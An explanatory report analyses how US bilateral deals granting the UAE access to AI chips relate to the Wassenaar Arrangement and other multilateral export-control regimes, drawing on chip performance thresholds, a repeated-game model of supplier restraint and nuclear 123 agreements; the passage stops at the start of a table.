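# Bilateral export deals for AI chips and model weights, and their effect on multilateral export controls

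## Export controls, multilateral regimes and bilateral deals

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Supplier states have coordinated these laws since the early Cold War, because one state's refusal achieves little if another makes the sale. In October 2022 the United States extended its own controls to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2024 it has also allowed access to those chips, and sometimes to the models, through separate arrangements with individual countries and companies. Whether these bilateral deals weaken the controls that states coordinate depends on which controls are meant and what they originally covered.

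In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into Country Group A:5. Members of this group get the most favourable licence exceptions in US rules, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). BIS also let the UAE government and approved companies receive AI chips without a licence. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) ties this step to a May 2025 cooperation framework between the two governments. The country table in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) marks the UAE under A:5 but under none of the four multilateral regimes, the groups of states that agree on common control lists.

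A country outside every multilateral export control regime obtained some of the best terms in US export law after a bilateral deal. Under the regimes' own rules, the United States did not break a promise to its fellow members, though that leaves other questions about the deal open.

### Licences, exceptions and the reach of US law

An export licence is a government's permission to send a stated quantity of a stated item to a stated recipient for a stated use. Under the US rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, a company applying to export AI chips must submit a purchase order and the shipment's total computing power, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order.

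A licence exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence. The exporter keeps records in case BIS asks for them. Exceptions can be narrow. The main one open to the UAE applies only when the final recipient and every end user are on a published list of approved entities. Separate rules cover AI chips shipped to the UAE. BIS kept its licence requirement for the country as a whole but lifted it for approved recipients.

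A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. US law treats it much like the original export, so a firm in Abu Dhabi that resells a server to a buyer in a third country may need US permission. It may also need permission to transfer the server to a new owner inside the UAE.

End-use controls depend on the buyer's purpose, so they can cover items that appear on no list. They long concerned weapons of mass destruction, but in October 2022 BIS added the production of advanced chips in China. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper by Allen and Goldston for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the change. End-user controls depend on who the buyer is. The best known is the Entity List, a register of firms and institutions that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed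 that the licence requirement for AI chips also applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate. Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* summarises the guidance. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai therefore does not benefit from the UAE's new status.

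US export controls matter largely because they also apply to goods made abroad. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is based in California, but its H100 chip is made by TSMC in Taiwan. US controls can cover such chips under the foreign direct product rule. For the items and destinations that BIS specifies, the rule covers a foreign-made product if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if the equipment that made it is itself such a product. Chip factories everywhere use American design software and tools. In December 2024, the rule was extended to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin chip, and chips made with US machines were counted as US-origin. Allen and Goldston interpret this as covering practically every chip in the world.

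No American ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Japan lacked one in 2019, when it began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, where the Japanese licensing requirement did not apply. The foreign direct product rule closes that route for American technology. It also lets Washington make chip deals on its own, because it can allow or block supply to a third country without asking Taiwan, where the factories are, or any multilateral regime.

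### Four regimes and their stricter predecessor

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and AI chips would naturally belong on its list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear exports, the Missile Technology Control Regime missiles and drones, and the Australia Group chemical and biological items. All four work in much the same way. Members agree on a list of items by consensus, put it into their own national law, and decide for themselves whom to license. No regime can penalise a member that ignores the list.

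The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including Russia and India. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts China and Israel among the notable non-members. Members report certain transfers to one another twice a year, but they have no tools within the arrangement to make another member conform, as Shivakumar, Wessner and Tomoshige point out in CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*. If one member denies a sale, another may still approve it.

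The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies denied technology to the Soviet bloc, was much stricter than Wassenaar. Its 17 members were all American allies. A member needed the others' agreement to sell an embargoed item, which gave each member a veto, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes COCOM as having no veto over proposed exports. The Center says COCOM did have a "no undercut" rule, which barred a member from approving a sale that another had refused, and that Wassenaar has no such rule.

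Wassenaar was deliberately designed this way. James Lewis wrote in 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that it took almost three years to negotiate and was part of an effort to bring Russia and the former Warsaw Pact countries into a cooperative order. Its founding document rules out controls directed against any state or group of states. Keeping advanced technology from China would be a job like COCOM's, and Wassenaar has neither the membership nor the powers to do it.

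Some countries outside the regimes apply similar controls, including Taiwan, Singapore, Israel and the UAE. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025) refers to all four regimes. In June 2025 a UAE delegation attended a Wassenaar technical briefing in Vienna and reported progress in matching its national lists to Wassenaar's, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الإمارات تستعرض في فيينا تجربتها الرقابية على الصادرات* (roughly, "The Emirates presents its export control experience in Vienna"). A non-member may thus have respectable controls on paper, but neither those controls nor membership would prove that it enforces them.

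### Wassenaar's deadlock and "Wassenaar minus one"

Consensus also gives every member a veto over the list. Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The other members cannot expel Russia because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, and creating one would require Russia's vote, as Junusova and Reinsch explain in CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. Even when members cooperate, a new item can take up to three years to reach the list.

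Countries seeking to join face the same obstacle. Montenegro's government has complained that Russia is blocking the country's admission even though Montenegro meets all the conditions, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). A chip buyer such as the UAE could not count on being admitted, however good its export controls were.

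Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on routine updates to its control lists, so "deadlock" is slightly too strong a word, but they cannot add the technologies over which they are competing. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records agreed changes to the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights. The next plenary, the arrangement's thirtieth-anniversary meeting, is due in Vienna in December 2026.

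Governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls in their own national laws, a practice known as "Wassenaar minus one". Between February and October 2024 France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Spain, Australia, Japan and Norway, among others, introduced or widened national controls on emerging technologies, often quantum computers and semiconductors. In September 2024 BIS rewarded the practice by creating a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls of their own. Junusova and Reinsch counted eleven countries eligible for at least some of the 24 technologies it covered. A country that matched an American control got easier trade with the United States in that item without needing a treaty.

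The weakness of relying on national control lists is that they do not quite match. Because goods move freely within the European Union (EU), an exporter can move an item from a member state that controls it to one that does not, and ship it out of the EU from there. Member states still keep national lists. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) reports that Finland's list covers high-performance chips such as graphics processors, and the Dutch list covers chipmaking equipment.

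The European Commission wanted a single list, but it can amend the common EU list only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under the regimes or treaties, and Wassenaar had agreed to nothing on these items. In May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". On that basis the Commission added a separate block of entries, numbered in the 500s, through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Matching British entries followed on 16 December, as EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) noted in advance.

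The new entries are commitments among EU states that the Wassenaar Arrangement as a whole never adopted. They cover risks that the EU states agreed to address but on which the multilateral regimes could not reach unanimity (University of Liège, 2025). According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, by the end of 2025 a growing number of states were also adopting controls without the regimes' agreement, though nobody was making a significant effort to dismantle the regimes.

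Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement began in 2022, and the first wave of national control lists came in 2024, before the UAE framework existed. Wassenaar's weakness in 2026 therefore cannot be attributed to the chip deals without evidence of what they added.

### Measuring a chip, and looking for it on the list

To check whether Wassenaar covers AI chips at all, one needs the unit in which the newer rules count them. Total processing performance (TPP) combines how fast a chip calculates with how long the numbers are that it calculates with. In the EU regulation, whose definition follows the American one, the formula is

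TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The factor of 2 reflects manufacturers' practice of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

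Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the score is the same. TPP does not account for memory. The later H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, which makes it more useful for running large models. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, treats the two chips as equal in processing performance.

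The US licence requirement for the most powerful chips begins at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. It also applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) reaches 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses a TPP ceiling of 21,000, which is high enough to include the H200. An earlier exception, the Bureau's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, allowed each recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

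The Wassenaar list has no threshold for total processing performance (TPP). The EU's entry for chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more is in the 500 series, which is separate from the entries the Commission adopted from the multilateral regimes. Allen and Goldston describe the American AI-chip controls as targeting items that the multilateral agreements do not cover. The changes announced after the December 2025 plenary contain nothing on AI-chip controls.

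The part of the EU list inherited from Wassenaar has two older entries relevant to AI hardware. One names "neural network integrated circuits" without a performance figure, but a note beside it refers readers to the new entry for chips at 6,000 and above. The other rates whole computers by adjusted peak performance, which measures arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientific simulation needs that kind of arithmetic, while AI work mostly uses much shorter numbers. A large enough machine built from H100s might still cross the computer threshold, so Wassenaar controls may cover some AI hardware. But the inherited list has no entry that controls the chips in these deals by their AI performance.

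### Three meanings of multilateral control

People who worry that a chip deal undermines "multilateral control" may mean the formal regimes, the informal matching of controls among a few supplier states, or an AI agreement that does not yet exist. A deal can damage one of these without damaging another.

The UAE deal breaks no rule of the formal regimes. Their control list does not cover H100-class chips by total processing performance (TPP), and if it did, the US government would still decide whether to license them. The deal could do harm only indirectly, if other suppliers drew conclusions from American conduct about how to treat items that the regimes do cover.

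By contrast, allies now have common thresholds for AI chips, and their controls are becoming more closely aligned. A second EU update, which took effect on 20 November 2026, adds data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92, the same density figure as in the US rule (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026). Nvidia's older A100 has a TPP of about 4,990, which put it under US control but below the EU's 2025 threshold. The update now covers it because its performance density is about 6.0 per square millimetre.

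The EU and the United States have aligned their lists of controlled items but not their lists of favoured customers. The EU's standing authorisation for low-risk destinations, EU001, covers Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland with Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not the UAE. A European exporter therefore cannot use it to send an H100 to the UAE, while an American exporter can ship the same chip to an approved recipient there without a licence. The practical effect is probably small today, because nearly all such chips fall under US law wherever they are. It would grow if Europe or Japan made competitive chips of its own.

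This kind of alignment depends on political will, and suppliers have undercut one another before. When China tried to build a domestic chip industry in the 1990s under its Project 909, Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive equipment while US officials were still debating whether to license American firms, according to Shivakumar, Wessner and Tomoshige, citing Reinsch. The Netherlands and Japan did adopt controls on chipmaking tools in 2023 after talks with Washington, but allied governments mostly lack anything like the US Entity List and have less legal power than the United States to restrict what their citizens do for foreign chipmakers. Some in Congress want to press allies to act faster through the proposed MATCH Act, which would let the United States impose controls unilaterally if allies had not agreed within 150 days. In his CEPA article, Lewis thinks this is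 a poor opening position with European governments that already distrust Washington.

The possible future agreement on AI is the most speculative of the three, and chips have a different role in it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would check how states regulate the most advanced AI models. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would support it by barring states without a certified system of regulation from importing state-of-the-art chips. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives every such chip a unique identity, then add audits of who holds the chips, and later add technical features on the chips themselves. Belfield thinks this is feasible because the supply chain is so narrow. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, compared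 with 6 to 59 worldwide for each dual-use item on the NSG's list.

Under Belfield's scheme, states get access to chips in return for accepting inspection. A bilateral deal provides the same access on whatever terms the two governments agree. A deal that includes a registry and audits could serve as a trial of the larger arrangement, but one that consists mainly of investment pledges gives the recipient less reason to accept inspection later, since it already has its chips. Belfield also assumes that leading AI models will keep needing very large concentrations of chips. He concedes that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken his case, and that the institutions could take decades to build.

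## Saying how a deal could weaken or strengthen a regime

A chip deal between Washington and Abu Dhabi changes what those two parties may do with each other. It weakens controls that other states share only if it leads another buyer, another supplier or a member of the regime to behave differently, or if the chips reach someone the shared controls were meant to exclude. The statement "the deal undermines multilateral controls" therefore contains several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. Testing each one requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the deal, since buyers bargain, suppliers compete and chips go missing anyway.

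### Five ways to weaken shared controls

The most familiar worry is that other buyers will demand the same terms. This weakens the regime only if a government treats the first deal as its benchmark and the supplier then gives way. A demand alone is weak evidence because it is easy to make. *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, an essay on the exemption that opened nuclear trade to India, reports that in 2008 a North Korean diplomat who wanted a reactor running before North Korea disarmed told an American, "You did it for India." North Korea never got the reactor. Better evidence would be a run of later deals with looser conditions for countries whose records are no better, ideally with negotiators citing the earlier deal. The claim that the first deal set a damaging precedent fails if the supplier refuses later buyers or holds them to stricter terms.

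Suppliers may also copy one another. Once one government has made a sale, a second may no longer see any point in refusing a similar one, and approve it. If this happens, approvals to the same or similar destinations would follow soon after the first sale, and officials would cite that sale to defend them. Evidence that the second supplier had planned to sell all along, or that it kept refusing while its companies lost business, would count against the claim. The copying may show up more in the conditions of sale than in the number of sales, in which case a count of new contracts would miss it. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that nuclear suppliers under market pressure competed to offer the loosest rules on how a buyer could use the product.

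A deal can also weaken a regime more slowly, if case-by-case favour replaces common criteria. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* uses the political scientist John Ruggie's distinction between multilateral arrangements, which apply general principles of conduct to everyone, and bilateral ones, which differentiate case by case. A sign of the change is that officials judge countries by how useful they are rather than by conditions that any country could meet. Other states then no longer know what they would have to do to qualify, so they have less reason to try.

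The reasons officials give are the natural evidence, and they are mixed for the July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Commerce Department cited Emirati help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, along with the country's trade with the United States and its investments there, worth over $1 trillion. Few other countries could offer the same. But the law firm Baker McKenzie lists another official reason that any government could match, the UAE's commitment to effective export controls.

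The procedure for approving more Emirati companies is just as ambiguous. BIS will weigh each applicant's compliance capabilities and track record, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined". If BIS published its criteria and turned down a friend who failed them, that would be strong evidence that favour was not deciding approvals. In Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy saw a shift from multilateral coordination to transactional deals. But secrecy makes it harder to tell how much favour matters, and much about the deals' terms was still unknown when Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* reviewed them.

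A deal can weaken a regime through leakage, when barred users get chips or computing time through the partner, even if no government changes its policy. Axios reported that some in Washington feared in 2025 that China would get American chips through Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other third countries. The deal is at fault only if barred users get more chips, or more computing time on them, than they would have got through ordinary smuggling. The signs would be chips that auditors cannot find, seizures at borders, or barred customers renting capacity in the partner's data centres. A clean audit by inspectors who can open the racks is evidence against leakage, but a lack of reported cases is only weak evidence if nobody has looked. Leakage also contributes to the other mechanisms, because a supplier has less reason to keep restricting its exports if barred users get chips anyway.

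Finally, a deal may reduce the reward for belonging to a regime. The UAE entered Country Group A:5, a status that National Law Review describes as "generally reserved for close U.S. allies and partners", without belonging to any of the four regimes. This would weaken the regimes if another state then decided that joining, or keeping up with the rules, was no longer worth the trouble. *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* reports one such reaction in the nuclear field, where at least one government put off accepting wider inspections after the United States announced its deal with India. In export controls, the signs would be abandoned applications and members falling behind on their control lists. The loss may be small for Wassenaar, where membership was already a weak incentive because Russia can block any applicant, as Montenegro has found.

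### Three ways to strengthen them

A deal can strengthen a regime by leading a country outside it to pass or enforce export control laws when it otherwise would not have. Refused licences and prosecutions are better evidence of this than new control lists, which are easy to copy. UAE officials reported progress in matching Wassenaar's lists in June 2025, one month after the framework with Washington, so at least some of that work must have started before the framework. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, already obliges every country to control trade in items useful for weapons of mass destruction. A pledge to adopt export controls is therefore partly a promise to carry out an existing duty, though AI chips go well beyond what the resolution was meant to cover.

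A good deal could also become the model for later ones. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the Gulf as "setting a precedent for other regions to follow". Buyers who demand equal terms also treat an earlier deal as a precedent, but here the precedent would strengthen the controls. The first deal has served as a template if the next agreement has equally strong audits and limits on resale, but only as leverage if the next buyer gets the same quantity of chips and negotiates the audits away. Checking which has happened requires comparing the agreements clause by clause, because a later deal could resemble an earlier one in either case.

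Access may also secure compliance that a ban would not. For that to happen, the recipient must make a substantial concession that it had refused while it was cut off, and keep to it after the chips arrive. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is a doubtful example. In 2024 it sold its stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, which helped clear the way for a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft. But according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, control of those stakes passed to a new investment vehicle under the same Emirati national security adviser who controls G42.

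A reversal by the buyer after delivery would count heavily against this claim. Sellers have the most leverage before they ship, and they keep some afterwards only because chips age and the buyer will want the next generation. So a promise the buyer keeps through one upgrade cycle is stronger evidence than one kept while the first order is pending.

### The supplier's choice as a repeated game

The mechanism in which suppliers copy each other is the easiest of these to state exactly. Suppose two supplier states each decide, in every period, whether to sell a sensitive item to a buyer that neither wants to have it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one sells alone, it gets 5, because it wins the whole contract and the influence that comes with it, while the other gets 0. If both sell, they split the market and the technology spreads, so each gets 1.

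If the game is played once, each side does better by selling, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other sells. Both therefore sell and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Repetition gives them a way out. Let each supplier follow a simple rule: hold back as long as the other does, and after any sale by the other, sell in every later period. Write δ for the weight that a supplier gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.5, a payoff one period away counts half as much as the same payoff now. Continued restraint is then worth

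3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

and selling now, followed by joint selling for good, is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as selling when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the gain from cheating once. The denominator is the gap between selling alone and joint selling.

Now suppose that exceptions cut the value of joint restraint from 3 to 2.5, perhaps because the item now reaches some of the places that restraint was supposed to protect. The threshold becomes (5 − 2.5) / (5 − 1) = 0.625. For a supplier with δ = 0.6, restraint was worth 7.5 before the exceptions and selling was worth 6.5, so it held back. Restraint is now worth 6.25, less than selling, so it sells. A supplier with δ = 0.8 would still hold back, and one with δ = 0.4 would have sold even without the exceptions. In this example, the exceptions change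 the behaviour only of suppliers with δ between 0.5 and 0.625. That is a reason to check whether a government was already close to selling before blaming a deal for its decision to sell.

By the same arithmetic, a deal can strengthen a regime. If an exception brings the buyer under inspection and so raises the value of joint restraint to 3.5, the threshold falls to 0.375.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. If a supplier can sell for two periods before the other finds out, it collects 5 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.71. Regular reporting among members makes restraint easier by shortening that delay.

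The model simplifies real deals in several ways. Its payoffs are invented, so only the direction of the effects carries over to real cases. Patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because two patient suppliers will both sell if each expects the other to. The buyer makes no choices, although real buyers play suppliers against each other and may change their conduct in return for access. The model also treats the two suppliers as identical, but *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) relates sensitive nuclear exports to the supplier's strategic characteristics, which means that payoffs differ between governments. The only punishment in the model is to start selling, whereas governments can also put pressure on each other directly. In 1976 the United States pressed France to abandon sales of reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, to South Korea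 and Pakistan.

A more awkward omission is that the game treats every sale as a breach of the understanding, without considering what counts as cheating. When a publicly announced deal violates no rule, like the one with the UAE, other suppliers must decide whether the understanding still stands. Past conduct probably affects that judgement. Kaplow (2014) argues that an institution's record of violations shapes later compliance where members depend on reciprocity, and found strong support for this in data on the nuclear regime. But an authorised exception is not a violation, so Kaplow's result applies to exceptions only if other governments view them as they view violations.

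The game also applies to AI agreements that states might sign. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared list of countries subject to AI-chip controls and judges it difficult to make such an agreement robust against a member that later decides to break it. In the game, a supplier's δ can change after it signs. A new government may care less about the future, or the current one may conclude that it will soon lose its technological lead and that restraint will then protect little.

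### How many independent sellers there are

Restraint becomes harder with more suppliers, because one impatient seller is enough to end it. If each supplier independently had a 90 percent chance of holding back, two suppliers would both do so 81 percent of the time. All seven original members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would do so 48 percent of the time, and all 45 members it later had would do so less than 1 percent of the time. The group has nonetheless lasted for half a century, so its members' decisions can't have been independent. Large members pressure small ones, and many members have nothing very sensitive to sell.

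Gheorghe built a theory of nuclear proliferation on this problem. In it, great powers try to hold suppliers to common rules, and buyers look for differences between suppliers that they can exploit. A buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose 210 different groups of four to compete for its business. Even a buyer talking to one seller benefits from competition, because the seller knows it has rivals.

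In one of Gheorghe's cases, the Soviet Union offered Romania a reactor on condition that Romania return the spent fuel, from which plutonium can be extracted. Romania instead negotiated with Canada, France, Britain, Italy, Sweden, West Germany and the United States. Canada's offer was so generous that the head of its reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada won the contract, sealed in 1976, for five reactors of a type that produces more plutonium than the Soviet one. Two years later Romania bought shielded chambers for handling spent fuel from a French firm, which offered a better price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. France was already a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had been formed three years earlier. As American pressure through the group increased, Romania stopped buying from the West, and after 1989 it gave up the military side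 of its nuclear programme.

The wider pattern fits the theory. Seven of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons did so between 1945 and 1974, before the group existed, and two did so between 1975 and 1990. But many other things changed at the same time. Early (2020), reviewing Gheorghe's article in *Article Review 136*, finds the growth of treaties, norms and national controls a simpler explanation for the slowdown. Early adds that suppliers learned from India's 1974 test which technologies were unsafe to share. The two accounts disagree about causes, but neither gives much support for loosening common rules. If Early is right, the rules themselves did more to slow proliferation, and damaging them would do more harm.

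The market for leading AI chips is far more concentrated than the nuclear market, as Belfield's count of manufacturers shows. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at more than 92 percent. The number of firms matters less, however, than the number of governments that can approve a sale, which is close to one under the foreign direct product rule. Gheorghe notes that buyers cannot play suppliers off against each other when there is only one, and that the nuclear market hardly ever had only one supplier.

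The supplier game, in which suppliers copy each other's deals, describes the chip market itself poorly because few suppliers are able to do the copying. France could answer an American reactor sale by selling a reactor of its own, but no ally can answer the UAE deal by exporting a rival to Nvidia's chips without American permission. People who warn that "others will follow" therefore need to say who the others are.

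A Gulf government that dislikes American conditions can threaten to buy from Chinese chipmakers, its main alternative. The better Chinese chips become, the less Washington can ask for in any deal for its own. China is the main target of the controls and never agreed to hold back, so its sales would not be a breakdown of joint restraint. Steinfeld argues that the controls themselves have spurred Chinese investment, including a $40 billion government chip fund that followed earlier funds of about $20 billion and $27 billion. If that is right, the United States is only temporarily the near-sole seller, and a government that expects to lose that position has a motive to sell now.

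The machines that make chips also have independent suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Japanese firms make other essential tools. American law covers many of these products, but the US needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to enforce it. In 2020 some foreign companies were already marketing equipment as free of US export rules, and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that foreign suppliers could meet 70 percent of Chinese demand for American chip technology. Steinfeld thinks it is unrealistic to expect allies to keep matching American controls, and suspects that some will enjoy US military protection while keeping as much chip trade with China as they can.

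The game applies here because a Dutch minister whom Washington asks to forgo sales of chipmaking machines to China may point to the chips that American firms are selling in the Gulf. The causal chain is longer than in the nuclear case, since the concession concerns one product and the reaction another, so an analyst would want to see the Dutch or Japanese government loosen licences for chipmaking machines and cite the chip deals as a reason. Tighter European controls after a deal, such as the EU's additions of November 2025, are evidence against a weakening effect, unless officials had settled them before the deal.

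### The reply that regimes have always lived with exceptions

Defenders of bilateral deals can answer that no regime has ever treated all countries alike. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, makes this argument most carefully, modeling the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states renounced nuclear weapons, as a contract that the nuclear powers offered to everyone else. States that would lose little by signing, such as Mexico and Morocco, accepted the treaty as it stood. States with more to lose had to be persuaded individually, usually with a security guarantee or a threat. When South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. States with the most to lose stayed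 outside the treaty, and some faced sanctions.

On this account, bilateral deals are part of how a multilateral regime works. An offer generous enough to win over the most reluctant state would give all the others more than they need to join, so the founders do better to set modest common terms and bargain separately with the reluctant states. Gheorghe's supplier cartels also allow exceptions in special circumstances, if the buyer accepts inspections of all its nuclear facilities.

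A deal does not harm a regime merely by being bilateral. American threats and promises to South Korea, for example, supported a treaty that also applied to other states. That example is a weaker defense of deals that give the buyer access without bringing it under a common rule. No comparable treaty covers AI chips, and the Wassenaar control list has no entry that defines them by AI performance, so a chip deal has much less to supplement. At most, it can bring the recipient closer to American controls or to those that allies have adopted in parallel.

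Verdier's model also treats the nuclear suppliers as a single player and leaves out their dealings with one another, so it cannot show that an exception is safe when several independent suppliers are watching. The assumption of a single supplier is closer to the truth for AI chips than it ever was for reactors, as long as Washington controls almost the whole supply, but it fails for the machines that make the chips.

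## How nuclear cooperation agreements bind the buyer

A reactor makes plutonium for as long as it runs, so a nuclear supplier has to worry about its customer for decades. The United States manages this risk through bilateral agreements named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Without a 123 agreement, an American company cannot sell a country a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel. The United States has 26 of these agreements, covering 50 countries, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). They are the most developed form of conditional supply and have been in use long enough to have a track record.

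An agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to license each export, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress (Kerr and Nikitin 2026). The act does not require an agreement for nuclear-related dual-use goods, which go through the Commerce Department, as AI chips do.

### What the Atomic Energy Act requires

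Section 123 sets nine conditions for an agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons. The buyer must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, on all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers. Congress added that condition in 1978. Safeguards on American supplies must continue permanently. The buyer may not use those supplies for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose, and must physically protect them against theft.

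The buyer needs American consent to pass supplied material to anyone else, to store plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and to enrich or reprocess. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors mostly use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent, and the same machines can produce both. This requirement also covers material produced with American supplies, so plutonium made in an American reactor needs consent even if the uranium came from elsewhere. The foreign direct product rule for chips similarly covers items made abroad with American technology.

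A consent right restrains the buyer only while the supplier is willing to refuse. In 1978 Japan asked the United States for permission to send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing, and the United States agreed. It gave similar approvals until 1988, when a revised agreement granted Japan advance consent for thirty years of such transfers.

If the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the return of what it supplied and of any weapons-usable material made with it. American law also requires exports to stop after a test, a serious safeguards violation or a material breach of the 123 agreement. The president can waive this requirement by finding that stopping exports would seriously damage non-proliferation aims or endanger American security, and Congress then has 60 days to object.

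Congress also reviews each agreement for 90 days of continuous session before it takes effect. An agreement that meets all nine conditions can enter into force unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which the president can veto. If the president exempts an agreement from any condition, it can enter into force only if Congress votes to approve it. Every 123 agreement now in force counts as non-exempt, though Congress passed a special law to waive some requirements for India.

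Congressional review has sometimes affected trade under an agreement even without a veto-proof majority to block it. Congress accepted the first agreement with China in 1985 but barred export licences until the president certified that China would use the supplies peacefully. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress suspended cooperation and demanded another certification. Trade under the agreement became possible only in 1998.

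### The inspector behind the promise

A 123 agreement is bilateral, but the United States relies mainly on a multilateral body, the IAEA, to find out whether the buyer keeps these promises. Governments that had no part in the sale also receive the agency's findings, so other suppliers need not rely on Washington's account of the buyer's conduct.

The agency's powers depend on what the buyer has signed. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires of states without nuclear weapons, inspectors are largely limited to the sites and activities the state has declared. Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s how much such inspections could miss. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement finalised in 1997, lets inspectors visit places with no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and investigate signs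 of undeclared work. By September 2026, 146 protocols were in force.

These arrangements suggest five questions to ask of any end-use pledge, for reactors or for chips.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer for a standard 123 agreement |
|---|---|---|
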